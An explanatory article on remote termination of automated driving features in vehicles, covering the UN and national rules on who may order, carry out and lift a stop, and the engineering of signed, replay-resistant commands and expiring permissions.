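# Remote termination of automated driving features: fleet-wide disablement, stopping a single vehicle, and reactivation

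## What remote termination is

Remote termination is an instruction from outside a vehicle that ends the use of an automated driving feature and keeps the feature unavailable until someone withdraws the instruction. The term comes from two sets of United Nations rules on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The forum that writes these rules, hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted Regulation No. 185 at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (UNECE, 2026).

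Two invented cases show what the instruction is for. In the first, engineers at a carmaker discover that one version of a motorway driving feature misjudges the speed of lorries merging from a slip road. Several thousand cars run that version. Most are parked or have a person driving, but a few hundred are driving themselves at 110 km/h, and nothing has yet gone wrong in any of them. The carmaker wants to disable the feature in every car that has it, whatever the car is doing. In the second case, a driverless taxi built for city streets has taken a wrong ramp onto a motorway, while the rest of the fleet runs the same software without trouble. The taxi company knows where the car is and wants to stop only that one, immediately.

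### The system, the feature and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driving. The US House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a discussion draft, also requires that the system can do this on a sustained basis, and limits the term to Levels 3 to 5 of the usual scale of automation. The definition therefore excludes cruise control and lane keeping, where a person watches the road throughout.

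*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides the driving task into operational functions, which are the small continuous corrections of steering, braking and acceleration, and tactical functions, such as perceiving the surroundings, choosing a speed and deciding whether to overtake. An active ADS performs both. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task, so a dispatcher who sends a taxi across town is not driving it.

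A feature is one application of an ADS for a particular operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and areas in which it is supposed to work. One car may have several features. The Commission's regulation, for instance, limits automated valet parking to 30 km/h and requires it to interact safely with any other ADS feature in the vehicle. Remote termination disables a feature rather than the whole car, so a car that loses its motorway feature may still park itself, and its owner may still drive it by hand. But if the fault lies in a component that both features share, such as the software that recognises objects, terminating only one of them leaves part of the hazard in place.

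A feature that reaches the edge of its ODD should detect this and stop driving in an orderly way. In the taxi on the motorway, that safeguard has already failed, because the system either has not detected that it is outside its ODD or has detected it and kept driving. A temporary position error can also make a car appear to have left its ODD when it is still inside, both to its own system and to a person watching it on a map. The European parking rules provide for this case and let the trip continue once the system confirms that the car is inside.

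When a feature can no longer continue, either a human takes over or the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping in lane. This is called fallback. The manoeuvre ends in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition (MRC), or a "mitigated risk condition" in the UN texts.

Those texts also sort features by whether they rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over when the system asks. ADSF-1 features do, and ADSF-2 features do not. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, the UN fallback user has to be inside the vehicle, correctly seated, able to drive and in contact with the steering control before the feature finishes deactivating. The widely used technical standard SAE J3016 recognises a remote fallback user, but the UN scheme has no such role, so an empty car under UN rules can only be running an ADSF-2 feature.

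Under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society behind that standard, both types must meet the same requirement when they have to stop by themselves after leaving the ODD. They must aim to stop in a safe location and in compliance with traffic rules. By April 2026, the UN expert group had not fully explored how far the two types may otherwise differ in fallback, and UNECE's *ADS* (2026) paper on the point recommended leaving out an explanation rather than speculating.

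### The states of a feature

The effect of a termination depends on what the feature is doing when the command arrives. UNECE's *ADS* proposal on operating modes distinguishes "ADS Off", in which something prevents the system from performing any activity, from "ADS On", in which either a feature is driving or the system is in "ADS Standby". Other proposals from 2025 are listed in the *WP.29 Regulatory Project* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. They include a British proposal on feature states from April, a Chinese one on the definition of "feature available" from October, and Australian and SAE proposals to clarify remote termination from December. A simplified scheme of five states is enough to follow a termination from start to finish.

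| State | What the feature is doing | Ordinary ways out | Effect of a remote termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | To available, when someone switches the system on and conditions suit | Goes to terminated |
| Available | Waiting for a request to drive | To active, on request; to off | Goes to terminated |
| Active | Driving | To off, when the user takes over or the trip ends; to fallback | Goes to fallback |
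| In fallback | Driving towards a handover or a stop | To off; to active again, if the design allows it | Goes on to terminated; the way back to active closes |
| Terminated | Nothing | To off, after rescission only | No change |

The third row matters most. An active feature cannot go straight to terminated, because nobody would be driving for some seconds. The European parking rules apply the same idea to ordinary deactivation, where the feature stays active until the deactivation process is complete or the vehicle has reached an MRC. For a moving car, the command therefore starts a fallback, which may end in any of several manoeuvres, and prevents the feature from starting again afterwards. If the car is parked in a garage, the command only needs to prevent the feature from starting.

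An older testing term, "abort criteria", covers both stopping a system and not starting it. The British standards body's vocabulary of automated vehicles (BSI, 2022) defines the term as conditions that make "termination or non-initiation" of the system necessary during authorised tests.

A terminated feature may look the same to the driver as one that is switched off. A person who has switched a feature off can switch it on again, but a terminated feature stays locked until the termination is formally withdrawn, which is called rescission. Rescission makes the feature eligible for use again, and the return to use is called reactivation.

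### Neighbouring actions

Several other remote actions resemble termination, and the closest is remote deactivation. EU rules provide for a remote intervention operator. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, this operator may do remotely what an on-board operator may do: activate, re-initialise or deactivate the ADS, request certain minimal risk manoeuvres, and change the itinerary. Such an operator could stop the stray taxi but could also activate its ADS again minutes later, so deactivation without a lock is not termination.

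Remote assistance, by contrast, is meant to keep a trip going. SAE's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes it as giving a vehicle guidance, suggestions or recommendations without directly controlling it, typically after the vehicle has met a situation beyond its design and asked for help. BSI (2023) is more explicit, excluding the driving task, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, so ordering a moving car to stop because it is dangerous does not qualify. Assistance also requires a system that can act on advice, and termination removes that ability.

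In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle performs some or all of the driving task. BSI's 2022 definition covered real-time performance of the driving task by a remote driver. The 2023 version also covers safety-critical intervention, from beyond line of sight, in the way the vehicle drives (BSI, 2023). A controller who presses a button to halt a taxi does not seem to be driving it, provided that the ADS itself chooses and executes the stop, because the controller decides that the car will stop but does not steer or brake it. The 2023 wording could still be read to include that controller. Some laws give both powers to the same person. Florida's "remote human operator", for example, may either perform the driving task or cause the vehicle to reach an MRC.

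The UN texts don't draw these boundaries clearly. UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the second version of the rules, counted 19 references to remote activity in the draft regulation but found a definition only for remote termination. It called for a distinction between remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. The regulation also uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and the accompanying guidance at first said that the experts had not agreed on definitions. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* has since proposed replacing that statement with a clarification that both terms mean support for tactical functions while the ADS continues to perform the entire driving task. On this reading, neither term covers remote termination.

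The terminology is not yet fully settled. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists remote intervention among the "non-ADS strategies" a manufacturer may use to respond when a police officer or other road-safety agent tells a car to pull over. Remote intervention could mean a suggestion to a system that keeps driving, or something much closer to a stop command. The expert group lists remote assistance as a topic missing from the first version of the rules, and ADS deactivation as a topic needing improvement.

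Software updates and recalls also differ from termination in that they are meant to fix the fault. An update replaces the code. A recall is a legal process in which a manufacturer notifies the owners of defective vehicles and remedies the defect, now often through an update. Termination prevents anyone from using the motorway feature but doesn't correct how it judges lorries. It is faster than a fix, which might take weeks to write and validate when the carmaker needs the feature off tonight. Termination can also be delivered as an update that only disables the feature, but an owner who postpones the update then postpones the termination too.

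When a regulator suspends a permit or approval, it takes a legal action that changes what a company may do. In the United Kingdom, the state will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation of the entity responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. California issues separate permits for testing and deployment. The US federal government has no prior approval to suspend, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a point the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American industry association, pressed in its comments on the UN draft.

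Remote termination is one technical way to carry out a suspension. A taxi company may instead stop dispatching its cars or put a safety driver in each one, so news that a service is suspended does not establish that anyone sent a termination command. A company may also terminate a feature without a regulator's involvement.

### A car with a driver and an empty taxi

If the carmaker terminates the motorway feature in every car that has it, the system in a privately owned car with a fallback user asks that person to take over. The person then drives the rest of the journey manually, and the owner has lost a convenience. The handover is difficult because the request has nothing to do with the road ahead, and the person may have been reading. This is why the UN rules require an ADSF-1 feature to assess whether the fallback user is awake and correctly seated. The Alliance supports the principle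 but objects that the rules don't define "awake" or "correctly seated" clearly enough for manufacturers to apply them consistently.

If nobody takes over, the car has to stop by itself. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which according to GlobalAutoRegs will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when the fallback user fails to take over, and to be capable of changing lane while doing so. This is unavoidably awkward, because the car must get through traffic to a safe stop using the same software in which engineers have just found a fault. It depends on that software until it stops, rather than for the few seconds an attentive person would need to take over.

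An empty taxi has no driver to take over, so it depends on the automated feature to bring it to a stop. Once the feature is locked, the taxi cannot move itself out of a junction or make room for an ambulance, and a remote assistant has no active system to advise. Somebody must drive it by hand, if it has controls for a person, drive it remotely, if it has the equipment and the law permits, or tow it away. Some countries have assigned this work in advance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no user in charge. Japanese law requires a designated person who can reach the scene of a crash or incident and prevent danger on the road. An operator that terminates the feature across a whole city fleet at rush hour would need several hundred call-outs at once, rather than the one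 needed for a single taxi.

Ownership is only a rough guide to which of these problems will arise. A taxi with passengers must stop, like an empty one, because a passenger has no duty to take over and may be unable to drive. The passengers also need to be told why they have stopped and whether it is safe to get out. A private car with an ADSF-2 feature must also stop if its owner is asleep on the back seat when the command arrives. The car has a steering wheel and the owner may hold a licence, but nobody is ready to drive. Once the car has stopped, the owner can wake up, move to the front and drive home.

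## What the rules require and who can order it

A carmaker that finds a fault in its motorway feature can often disable it on its own, because it controls the software. The law matters more when the carmaker hesitates, or when a public authority wants the feature off and the company wants it on. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 add remote termination to international vehicle rules, but they don't create an international body that can send the command. Power over a company or its vehicles comes mainly from national and European law. Under most of those laws, authorities can act on a permit, an approval or a defect, but the company switches the feature off.

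### The UN texts and when they bind

UN Regulation No. 185 defines remote termination. UNECE identifies the adopted text as working document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, as amended by WP.29-199-07. The GTR is in a separate working document, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139. Main paragraphs 4 to 6 of the GTR correspond to paragraphs 6 to 8 of the Regulation, so a provision on the safety case at 5.3.1.3 in the GTR is at 7.3.1.3 in the Regulation.

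The summaries published with the two texts cover safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after sale. They leave out who must have the capability to terminate a feature, what the vehicle must do when the command arrives, and how long the feature stays inactive. Those points depend on the wording of the working documents and can't be inferred from the everyday description of termination as a stop with a lock.

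The Regulation had not entered into force by early December 2026. The forum approved the text in June, but parties to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty under which the Regulation will apply, can still object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the text a draft and gives them six months to do so. If more than one-fifth object, the Regulation is not adopted. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force when the six months end, which would be about 30 January 2027.

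Press accounts differed on when the Regulation would enter into force. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gave a date roughly one month after the June vote. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027, which matches the notice. The Regulation will not bind countries that object to it, and countries that agree to it can give notice that they will start applying it later.

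The GTR belongs to a separate treaty, the 1998 Agreement. UNECE records that twelve parties to the agreement voted for the GTR on 24 June 2026, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote placed the GTR in a global registry and changed no country's law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, each party should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a party that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and give the cause. An American carmaker therefore has no duty under the GTR to build a termination capability unless US regulators or Congress impose one.

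Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UNECE's account of the GTR's aims also suggests this. A manufacturer will therefore probably have to convince an assessor, with evidence, that its termination arrangements work. The accompanying guidance will influence the assessor's judgement, but it cannot fill a gap in the rules because, according to UNECE, it provides explanation and examples and adds no obligations.

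### Late changes to the termination provision

The provision was still causing difficulty at the end of 2025. The expert group had submitted a full draft of the Regulation on 10 November. On 4 December SAE proposed four clarifications, including one of the "provision on remote termination" (ADS-17-18). Australia then submitted its own proposal, ADS-17-27, which referred to "provisions" in the plural and reached a third revision on 22 December. The GlobalAutoRegs index gives only the papers' titles and dates, which show that two participants found the draft unclear, but not what confused them or what wording they wanted.

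The index also doesn't make clear whether the group accepted either proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists the documents related to the November draft but includes neither paper. It does list proposed clarifications, also dated 4 December, and a set of amendments that the UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, later approved. Either could include some of the wording from SAE or Australia.

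Changes the group agreed on did not always reach the text, either. In May 2026, GRVA's experts discovered that the group had left out the agreed content of another December paper, on keeping data from simulation tests, and they had to prepare revisions before the vote. Comparing the November wording with the adopted wording is the reliable way to find out what happened to the termination proposals.

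According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Australia's representative welcomed the drafts' recognition that the country is a party to the 1958 Agreement but does not issue type approvals. With no approval of its own to withdraw, Australia might well want a clear rule on who can disable a feature, although the reports do not connect its lack of type approvals with its proposal.

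More changes are likely. The group's list of provisions to improve, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, includes ADS deactivation and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. Any change to deactivation could also affect termination. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed permitting fallback to assisted driving. Under such a rule, a car that loses its motorway feature might leave the driver with lane keeping and cruise control instead of full manual driving. That would ease the handover, unless the assistance uses the same faulty software to detect lorries.

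According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's next mandate plans for at least two rounds of amendments. GRVA expects intermediate drafts by its January 2028 session and final drafts by January 2029.

### Who has which power

National and European rules divide responsibilities differently. The orders in the table may apply to a single vehicle, every vehicle of a type, or a company's fleet.

| Rules | Who may order a stop | Who carries it out | What the vehicle must do | Who may lift the order |
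|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Remote intervention operator, for one vehicle; national authorities or the Commission, for a type | The operator and the ADS; the manufacturer | Reach an MRC when the operator requests one; for a type, whatever the corrective measure requires | For one vehicle, the ADS or an operator confirms that the cause has gone; for a type, the authority |
| Germany | Technical supervisor, for one vehicle; the authorities, through the permits | The supervisor and the vehicle; the vehicle's keeper | Put itself into a minimal risk condition on deactivation | No separate lifting step for a supervisor's deactivation; the authorities, for permits |
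| Britain | Secretary of State, by suspending or withdrawing an authorisation | The authorised company and any licensed operator | Depends on the authorisation and its conditions | Secretary of State |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles, for a fleet; emergency officials, for an area | The permit holder | Stay within the restriction; leave or avoid the area | The department; emergency officials, for an area |
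| United States, federal | NHTSA, by ordering a recall | The manufacturer | No immediate stop under the recall statute | No release order; the manufacturer supplies a remedy |
| China | Market regulator, by ordering a recall | The manufacturer | Depends on the recall; a Level 3 system must stop safely if nobody takes over | No separate release step in the general recall rules |

### Orders to a single vehicle

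Stopping the stray taxi requires someone with authority over that one vehicle and a connection to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides for a remote intervention operator if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, so the manufacturer decides at the design stage whether anyone will hold that operator's powers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on European, Swiss and German requirements, adds that if the safety concept relies on such an operator, the system must provide a view of the passenger space and the vehicle's surroundings. An operator about to stop a taxi on a motorway can then see whether a lorry is close behind it and whether the passenger is wearing a seat belt.

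A 2026 amendment extended these rules beyond dual-mode vehicles, which a person can also drive, and adapted several definitions to the UN framework. The European Commission said this alignment was necessary for consistent interpretation internationally. The amendment does not add a lock to the operator's power to deactivate the ADS, so the lock has to come from another source.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Under section 1e, the vehicle must allow the supervisor to deactivate it at any time, and must then bring itself to a stop in a minimal risk condition.

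Section 1f requires the supervisor to deactivate the function without delay once the vehicle signals that this is necessary, to evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition, and to take any safety measures needed in response. The supervisor may also deactivate the function when the Act does not clearly require it. For example, a taxi that has failed to detect that it is on a motorway will not signal a need for deactivation, but the supervisor may still stop it. The supervisor would have to notice the error on a map or hear about it from a passenger or the police.

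The Act also requires a vehicle to maintain a sufficiently stable and protected radio link, particularly to its supervisor, and to put itself into a minimal risk condition if the link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it. A German driverless vehicle that cannot receive a stop command therefore has to stop anyway. This means a mobile network failure could stop many vehicles that have no fault at the same time.

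None of this applies to the carmaker's motorway feature if it relies on a person in the driving seat. Germany regulates such cars under sections 1a and 1b of the same Act, which require that the driver can override or deactivate the system at any time and takes over when the system signals, but do not assign the car a technical supervisor. A remote order to one private car would have to come from the carmaker, under whatever arrangements it has made with the owner.

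Police officers at the roadside can also order a vehicle to stop. The British proposal on road-safety agents would have an ADS detect and respond to instructions to pull over, give way, move out of the way or avoid a particular road, given by lights, siren, written sign or spoken message. A feature that relies on a fallback user may respond by handing control to that person. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the manufacturer may also let the officer drive the vehicle. An instruction to pull over ends once the officer waves the car on, so it does not by itself disable the feature for the next trip.

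California requires a company that wants to run vehicles without drivers to give the emergency services a plan explaining how to tell whether a vehicle is driving itself, how to take it out of autonomous mode and how to move it. The plan helps with a vehicle that has already stopped, but an officer following a moving one still has to contact the company.

### Orders to a whole fleet

If a manufacturer refuses to disable its motorway feature, European authorities can act against it under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on vehicle approval. A national authority that finds a serious risk can require corrective measures. If the manufacturer fails to act, the authority can restrict the vehicles' use or order a recall. The European Commission can impose measures across the EU. An authority could ask for remote termination because it is the quickest corrective measure available, but the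 manufacturer would still have to send the command.

An approval that one country grants under UN Regulation No. 185 is meant to be valid in others. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities in those other countries would also have the powers that paragraph 17 of the draft gives to approval authorities. The United Kingdom's representative answered that the paragraph applied only to the authority that granted the approval, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs. If a Dutch authority had approved the motorway feature and Norwegian police reported the fault, only the Dutch authority could use those powers. Norway would have to persuade it to act or rely on other law.

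A country could use the 1958 Agreement, which lets it prohibit the sale and use of approved vehicles that fail to conform, until someone corrects the failure. This power suits manufacturing errors, such as a wrong part, better than software faults. With a software fault, every affected car may match the approved version exactly, because that version contained the fault. The country would then probably have to argue that the feature never met the Regulation's requirements, which takes longer than showing that a part differs from the approved design.

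In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State suspend an authorisation or change its conditions. The government has planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so much of the detail depends on regulations made under the Act. Suspending an authorisation does not change the software in a car already on the road. The company has to make that change, and the authorisation's conditions are the natural place to require that it be able to do so.

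California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may suspend a company's permit immediately if it decides that the vehicles are unsafe for the public. Its current rules also allow narrower measures, such as limits on how many vehicles run, and where, when, how fast and in what weather. If a fleet has trouble only in heavy rain, the department can bar it from wet roads and leave the dry-weather service alone. The company could comply by shrinking the ODD in software or by not dispatching taxis when rain is forecast, and neither method necessarily involves termination.

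Since July 2026 California's emergency officials have also been able to send a company an electronic message that marks out an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. A taxi already inside has to keep driving in order to leave, so disabling its automated driving feature would strand it there. Companies therefore need at least two separate commands, one that moves vehicles away from a place and one that stops them from driving themselves.

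The US federal government has less immediate power. A manufacturer that decides its vehicle has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall, but only after investigating and letting the manufacturer present its case. The recall statute does not require manufacturers to keep a remote off switch or private owners to accept the repair. In practice, a manufacturer that operates its own taxis can ground them within hours and file the recall papers afterwards. A carmaker with several thousand customers cannot act as easily unless its software lets it disable the feature without their consent.

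Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes, so there is no federal approval to suspend, and any federal duty to terminate automated driving remotely would need another legal basis. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national programme for vehicles with automated driving systems that could provide one. Applicants would describe their protocols for obeying the law and for fallback. The terms and conditions of participation could in principle include a termination capability, but they would bind only the companies that joined.

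China has moved faster towards binding technical rules. Its delegate told GRVA in January 2026 that the national regulation drew on the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the resulting standard, GB 44721:2026, was published on 30 July 2026. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems and will apply to all vehicle types, including existing ones, from July 2028.

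Separate recall rules give Chinese regulators the power to compel a manufacturer to act. A manufacturer must stop selling vehicles with a confirmed defect and recall them, and the State Administration for Market Regulation can order the recall if it does not. Regulators also treat a remote software update that removes a safety defect as a recall, which the manufacturer must file with them. A manufacturer that disabled the motorway feature through an update could therefore have to report the update as a recall, even if it considered the change temporary.

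### Who may lift the order

A stop is easier to lift when it concerns one vehicle. Under the European rules described in *Automated vehicles*, a vehicle may leave an MRC only after the system's self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. Self-checks work well for a blocked sensor, which the system can test again, but badly for the motorway feature's fault, because the software does not detect that it is misjudging merging lorries. A self-check could therefore pass in every one of the several thousand cars, and if that were enough to release the feature, the cars would reactivate it despite the termination.

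The German provisions on the technical supervisor have a similar gap. They require the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition after deactivation and the supervisor to contact the occupants and take the necessary safety measures, but they include no separate step for withdrawing the deactivation. A supervisor who stopped the stray taxi would need the company's own procedures to decide whether it could continue from the hard shoulder or had to stay deactivated until an engineer had examined it.

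When an authority suspends a company's permit or authorisation, the company cannot lift the suspension itself. In California it has to satisfy the DMV that it has corrected the cause, and in Britain the Secretary of State will decide. A company may have a repaired feature ready weeks before it regains permission to use it. It could also regain permission while some of its vehicles still run the old version, for example because they are parked underground without a signal. A sensible operator would keep the feature terminated in those vehicles.

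An American recall has no comparable step in which the regulator clears a feature for use again. The manufacturer chooses a remedy and reports on its progress. NHTSA can object if it finds the remedy inadequate, but does not ordinarily approve it in advance. A company that disabled a feature voluntarily can therefore switch it back on when it believes the repair works, unless a state permit or an agreement with the regulator prevents it.

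## Building and testing the termination command

The company that controls the software usually has to send the termination command, no matter who orders it. Its engineers need a command that reaches every intended vehicle and no others, and that outsiders can't forge. For example, a hypothetical company runs 2,000 robotaxis that each drive 300 km a day, with 800 on the road at any moment. The fleet covers 600,000 km a day, or about 417 km a minute. One evening the company decides to terminate the fleet's city driving feature.

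### One command, step by step

To authorise a termination, one person in the control centre first requests it and another approves it, which guards against a mistaken click and against an employee with a grudge. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which contains the international rules on vehicle cybersecurity, lists abuse of privileges by staff among the threats to a manufacturer's servers. It requires manufacturers to control user roles and give people the least access they need. French law already separates the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures, according to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024). Such a supervisor would be a natural choice to approve termination requests.

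A second approval also causes delay. If the approver takes ten minutes to answer the phone, the fleet drives about another 4,200 km with the feature in use. The company can limit this delay by letting one operator stop a single taxi and requiring two people only for larger groups.

The staff roles in existing designs do not fit a fleet-wide command very well. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) separate a remote operator, who handles one vehicle at a time, from a fleet manager, who oversees all of them and leaves safety-critical decisions to the operator. They accept that the fleet manager could also order a vehicle to stop, but doubt that someone watching a whole fleet would know enough about that vehicle's surroundings. With 800 taxis moving, nobody can check each one's surroundings before sending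 the command, so each vehicle has to plan its own stop.

Next, the server turns the decision into a list of vehicles. An outdated record may omit a taxi that received the faulty version yesterday, or include one that never had it. Showing the approver how many vehicles are on the list and how many are moving will expose a gross error. The command can also name the affected software version, so that each vehicle can compare it with its own. If the server selects vehicles by location, a taxi with a false position may be wrongly included or left out. Regulation No. 155 lists false satellite-positioning messages as a threat.

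The server then computes a digital signature for the command with a secret key, and each vehicle verifies it with the matching public key. If anyone alters the message on the way, the check fails. The signature protects against forgery and tampering only while the secret key stays secret, so the company should keep it in a hardware module that can sign messages without releasing the key. The signed message should contain the feature's name, the vehicles concerned, the time of issue and a serial number that rises with every command.

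The server sends the termination command over the mobile network, repeats it until the vehicle replies, and holds it for vehicles that are switched off. A second route, such as another mobile operator or the depot's own network, helps when the first fails. Regulation No. 155 requires recovery measures for servers that are critical to a service, and a server that sends termination commands is a clear example.

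When a command arrives, the vehicle checks the signature, whether the command is addressed to it, and whether the serial number is higher than that of the last command it accepted. The serial number protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. A replayed termination could stop a taxi after its repair, and a replayed rescission could unlock a feature that the company has since terminated again. To counter replay, Regulation No. 155 requires vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages, but a signature check alone will not catch a recorded message, because the message is genuine and intact. Age alone should not invalidate a termination, because a taxi that has spent three days in a garage without signal still needs to obey it.

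If the command passes, the vehicle sets the lock and then, if it is driving, starts the fallback. If the fallback started first, a computer restart during the stop could make the feature available again. For the same reason, the lock has to survive a restart. The software that receives the command and sets the lock should run separately from the driving software, because otherwise a crash in the driving software could prevent the vehicle from reading the command.

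The vehicle should then acknowledge separately that it has received the command, locked the feature and reached a safe state, because a taxi that has locked its feature may still be crossing a junction. A missing reply could mean that the vehicle missed the command, or that it obeyed and the reply was lost. Vehicles should sign their replies, since a forged one could remove a moving taxi from the list of vehicles still unaccounted for.

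The control centre and the vehicle each log what happened, including who approved the command and when each change of state took place, so investigators can tell whether the command was sent late or the vehicle responded late. The French ministry notes that the EU rules on fully automated vehicles require the event data recorder to store the remote operator's inputs. Regulation No. 155 treats unauthorised deletion of event logs as a threat and requires enough data to analyse both attempted and successful attacks, so the log should also include rejected commands.

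### A pushed command and the vehicles it misses

The process above uses a pushed command, which the server sends and the vehicle executes on receipt. It is fast, but it cannot stop a vehicle it does not reach. Suppose that 96% of the fleet, or 1,920 vehicles, acknowledge the command within a minute, leaving 80 that do not. If those 80 resemble the rest of the fleet, 32 are on the road and 48 are parked.

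At the fleet's average rate, the 80 missing taxis together cover about 1,000 km an hour, and the pushed command sets no limit on how long they continue. That figure may overstate the danger, because many of them will probably be switched off or parked underground, but one with a broken antenna could drive all night. The ten-minute wait for an approver still adds more driving at first, since the whole fleet covers as much distance in that time as the 80 missing taxis cover in about four hours.

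### A software update that removes the feature

The company could instead send an update that deletes the feature. This leaves no lock that could fail, and a restart cannot bring back the deleted code. But an update is slower. If vehicles install it four hours after its release on average, the fleet drives about 100,000 km in the meantime, unless the company brings its taxis in first.

Some of the delay comes from safety rules for updates. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis on the UN rules, lists three that apply to over-the-air updates: the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version if an update fails, it must have enough power to finish the update, and nobody may drive it during installation if that would be unsafe. An update to the taxi's driving software will therefore usually wait until the taxi has parked.

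UN Regulation No. 156, which sets the rules on updates, allows a vehicle to either restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed update. If the installation stops halfway, restoring the previous version brings back the hazardous feature. A manufacturer that removes a feature through an update should therefore choose the safe state and keep the feature locked until the installation succeeds.

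UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) includes a change of configuration parameters in its definition of a software update, so even a package that only changes a setting from "on" to "off" could fall under the Regulation. A manufacturer could more easily argue that the Regulation doesn't cover a pushed command that uses a locked state already present in the approved software. The definition doesn't clearly settle the question, so a manufacturer should ask its approval authority well before it needs to send an update or command.

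If the Regulation applies, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user the update's purpose, the expected time and which functions will be unavailable during installation. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded. UNECE also requires the manufacturer to document which systems the update may affect, whether it changes anything relevant to their approval, and that it has passed verification and validation. That work is slow during an emergency, but a company can write and validate a removal package in advance. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed revision of the guidance on Regulation No. 156 that covers updates after registration and over-the-air safeguards, though the guidance would remain voluntary.

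### A permission that expires

In a third design, the feature works only while the vehicle holds a valid permission, which the server renews at short intervals. The company terminates the feature by no longer renewing the permission. A vehicle that the server cannot reach also loses the feature when its permission expires, so this design can disable the feature on the 80 vehicles that the pushed command missed.

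Suppose each permission lasts an hour and the company stops all renewals at 20:00. Every permission will expire by 21:00, and a taxi that lost contact at 19:30 will lose its permission by 20:30. A vehicle that is moving when its permission expires needs only the extra time it takes to stop. These limits depend on a reliable clock. If a fault or tampering sets the vehicle's clock back, the permission lasts longer, so the vehicle should measure the permission's age with a counter that only runs forward.

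The drawback appears when the network fails but nothing is wrong with the vehicles. In the table, every vehicle renews its permission every five minutes, each renewal restarts the full period, and the 80 missing vehicles drive at the fleet's average rate.

| Permission lasts | Most that the 80 missing vehicles drive in total | Outage that all healthy vehicles can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 170 km | 5 minutes |
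| 1 hour | 1,000 km | 55 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4,000 km | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24,000 km | 23 hours 55 minutes |

With one-hour permissions, a two-hour outage would make all 800 moving taxis begin stopping within the same five minutes, which creates its own dangers. Germany requires a driverless vehicle to stop when its radio link fails, which works much like a very short permission. The right length depends on the hazard and the network's reliability, so a company with frequent half-hour outages could hardly use ten-minute permissions.

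A company can reduce this conflict by setting different conditions for starting and continuing a trip. Suppose a taxi needs a live check before each trip but may finish its current one under its one-hour permission. The 48 parked vehicles then cannot set off, and the 32 moving ones finish their trips and stay where they are. If those trips have 15 minutes left on average, the vehicles cover about 250 km in total instead of 1,000. During an outage, healthy taxis also finish their trips if they end within the hour.

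For the carmaker's motorway feature, the expiry time matters less for safety and more for convenience. An owner on holiday in a valley without signal would lose the feature and have to drive. That may justify a permission that lasts several days, but cars that can't be reached could then keep running faulty software for just as long.

The three designs work best together. The pushed command quickly disables the feature in most vehicles, the expiring permission limits how long the rest can keep using it, and a later update repairs or removes the faulty code.

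### The command as a security risk

A false termination command could stop 800 taxis in traffic, perhaps in tunnels and in front of fire stations. Blocking a genuine command could keep a dangerous feature in use. The design affects which attack is easier. An attacker who jams the network can keep the feature on if vehicles turn it off only when they receive a command. If the feature instead runs on a permission that expires unless renewed, jamming eventually turns it off. Using both designs makes blocking a command less useful to an attacker, but jamming could still cause a stoppage.

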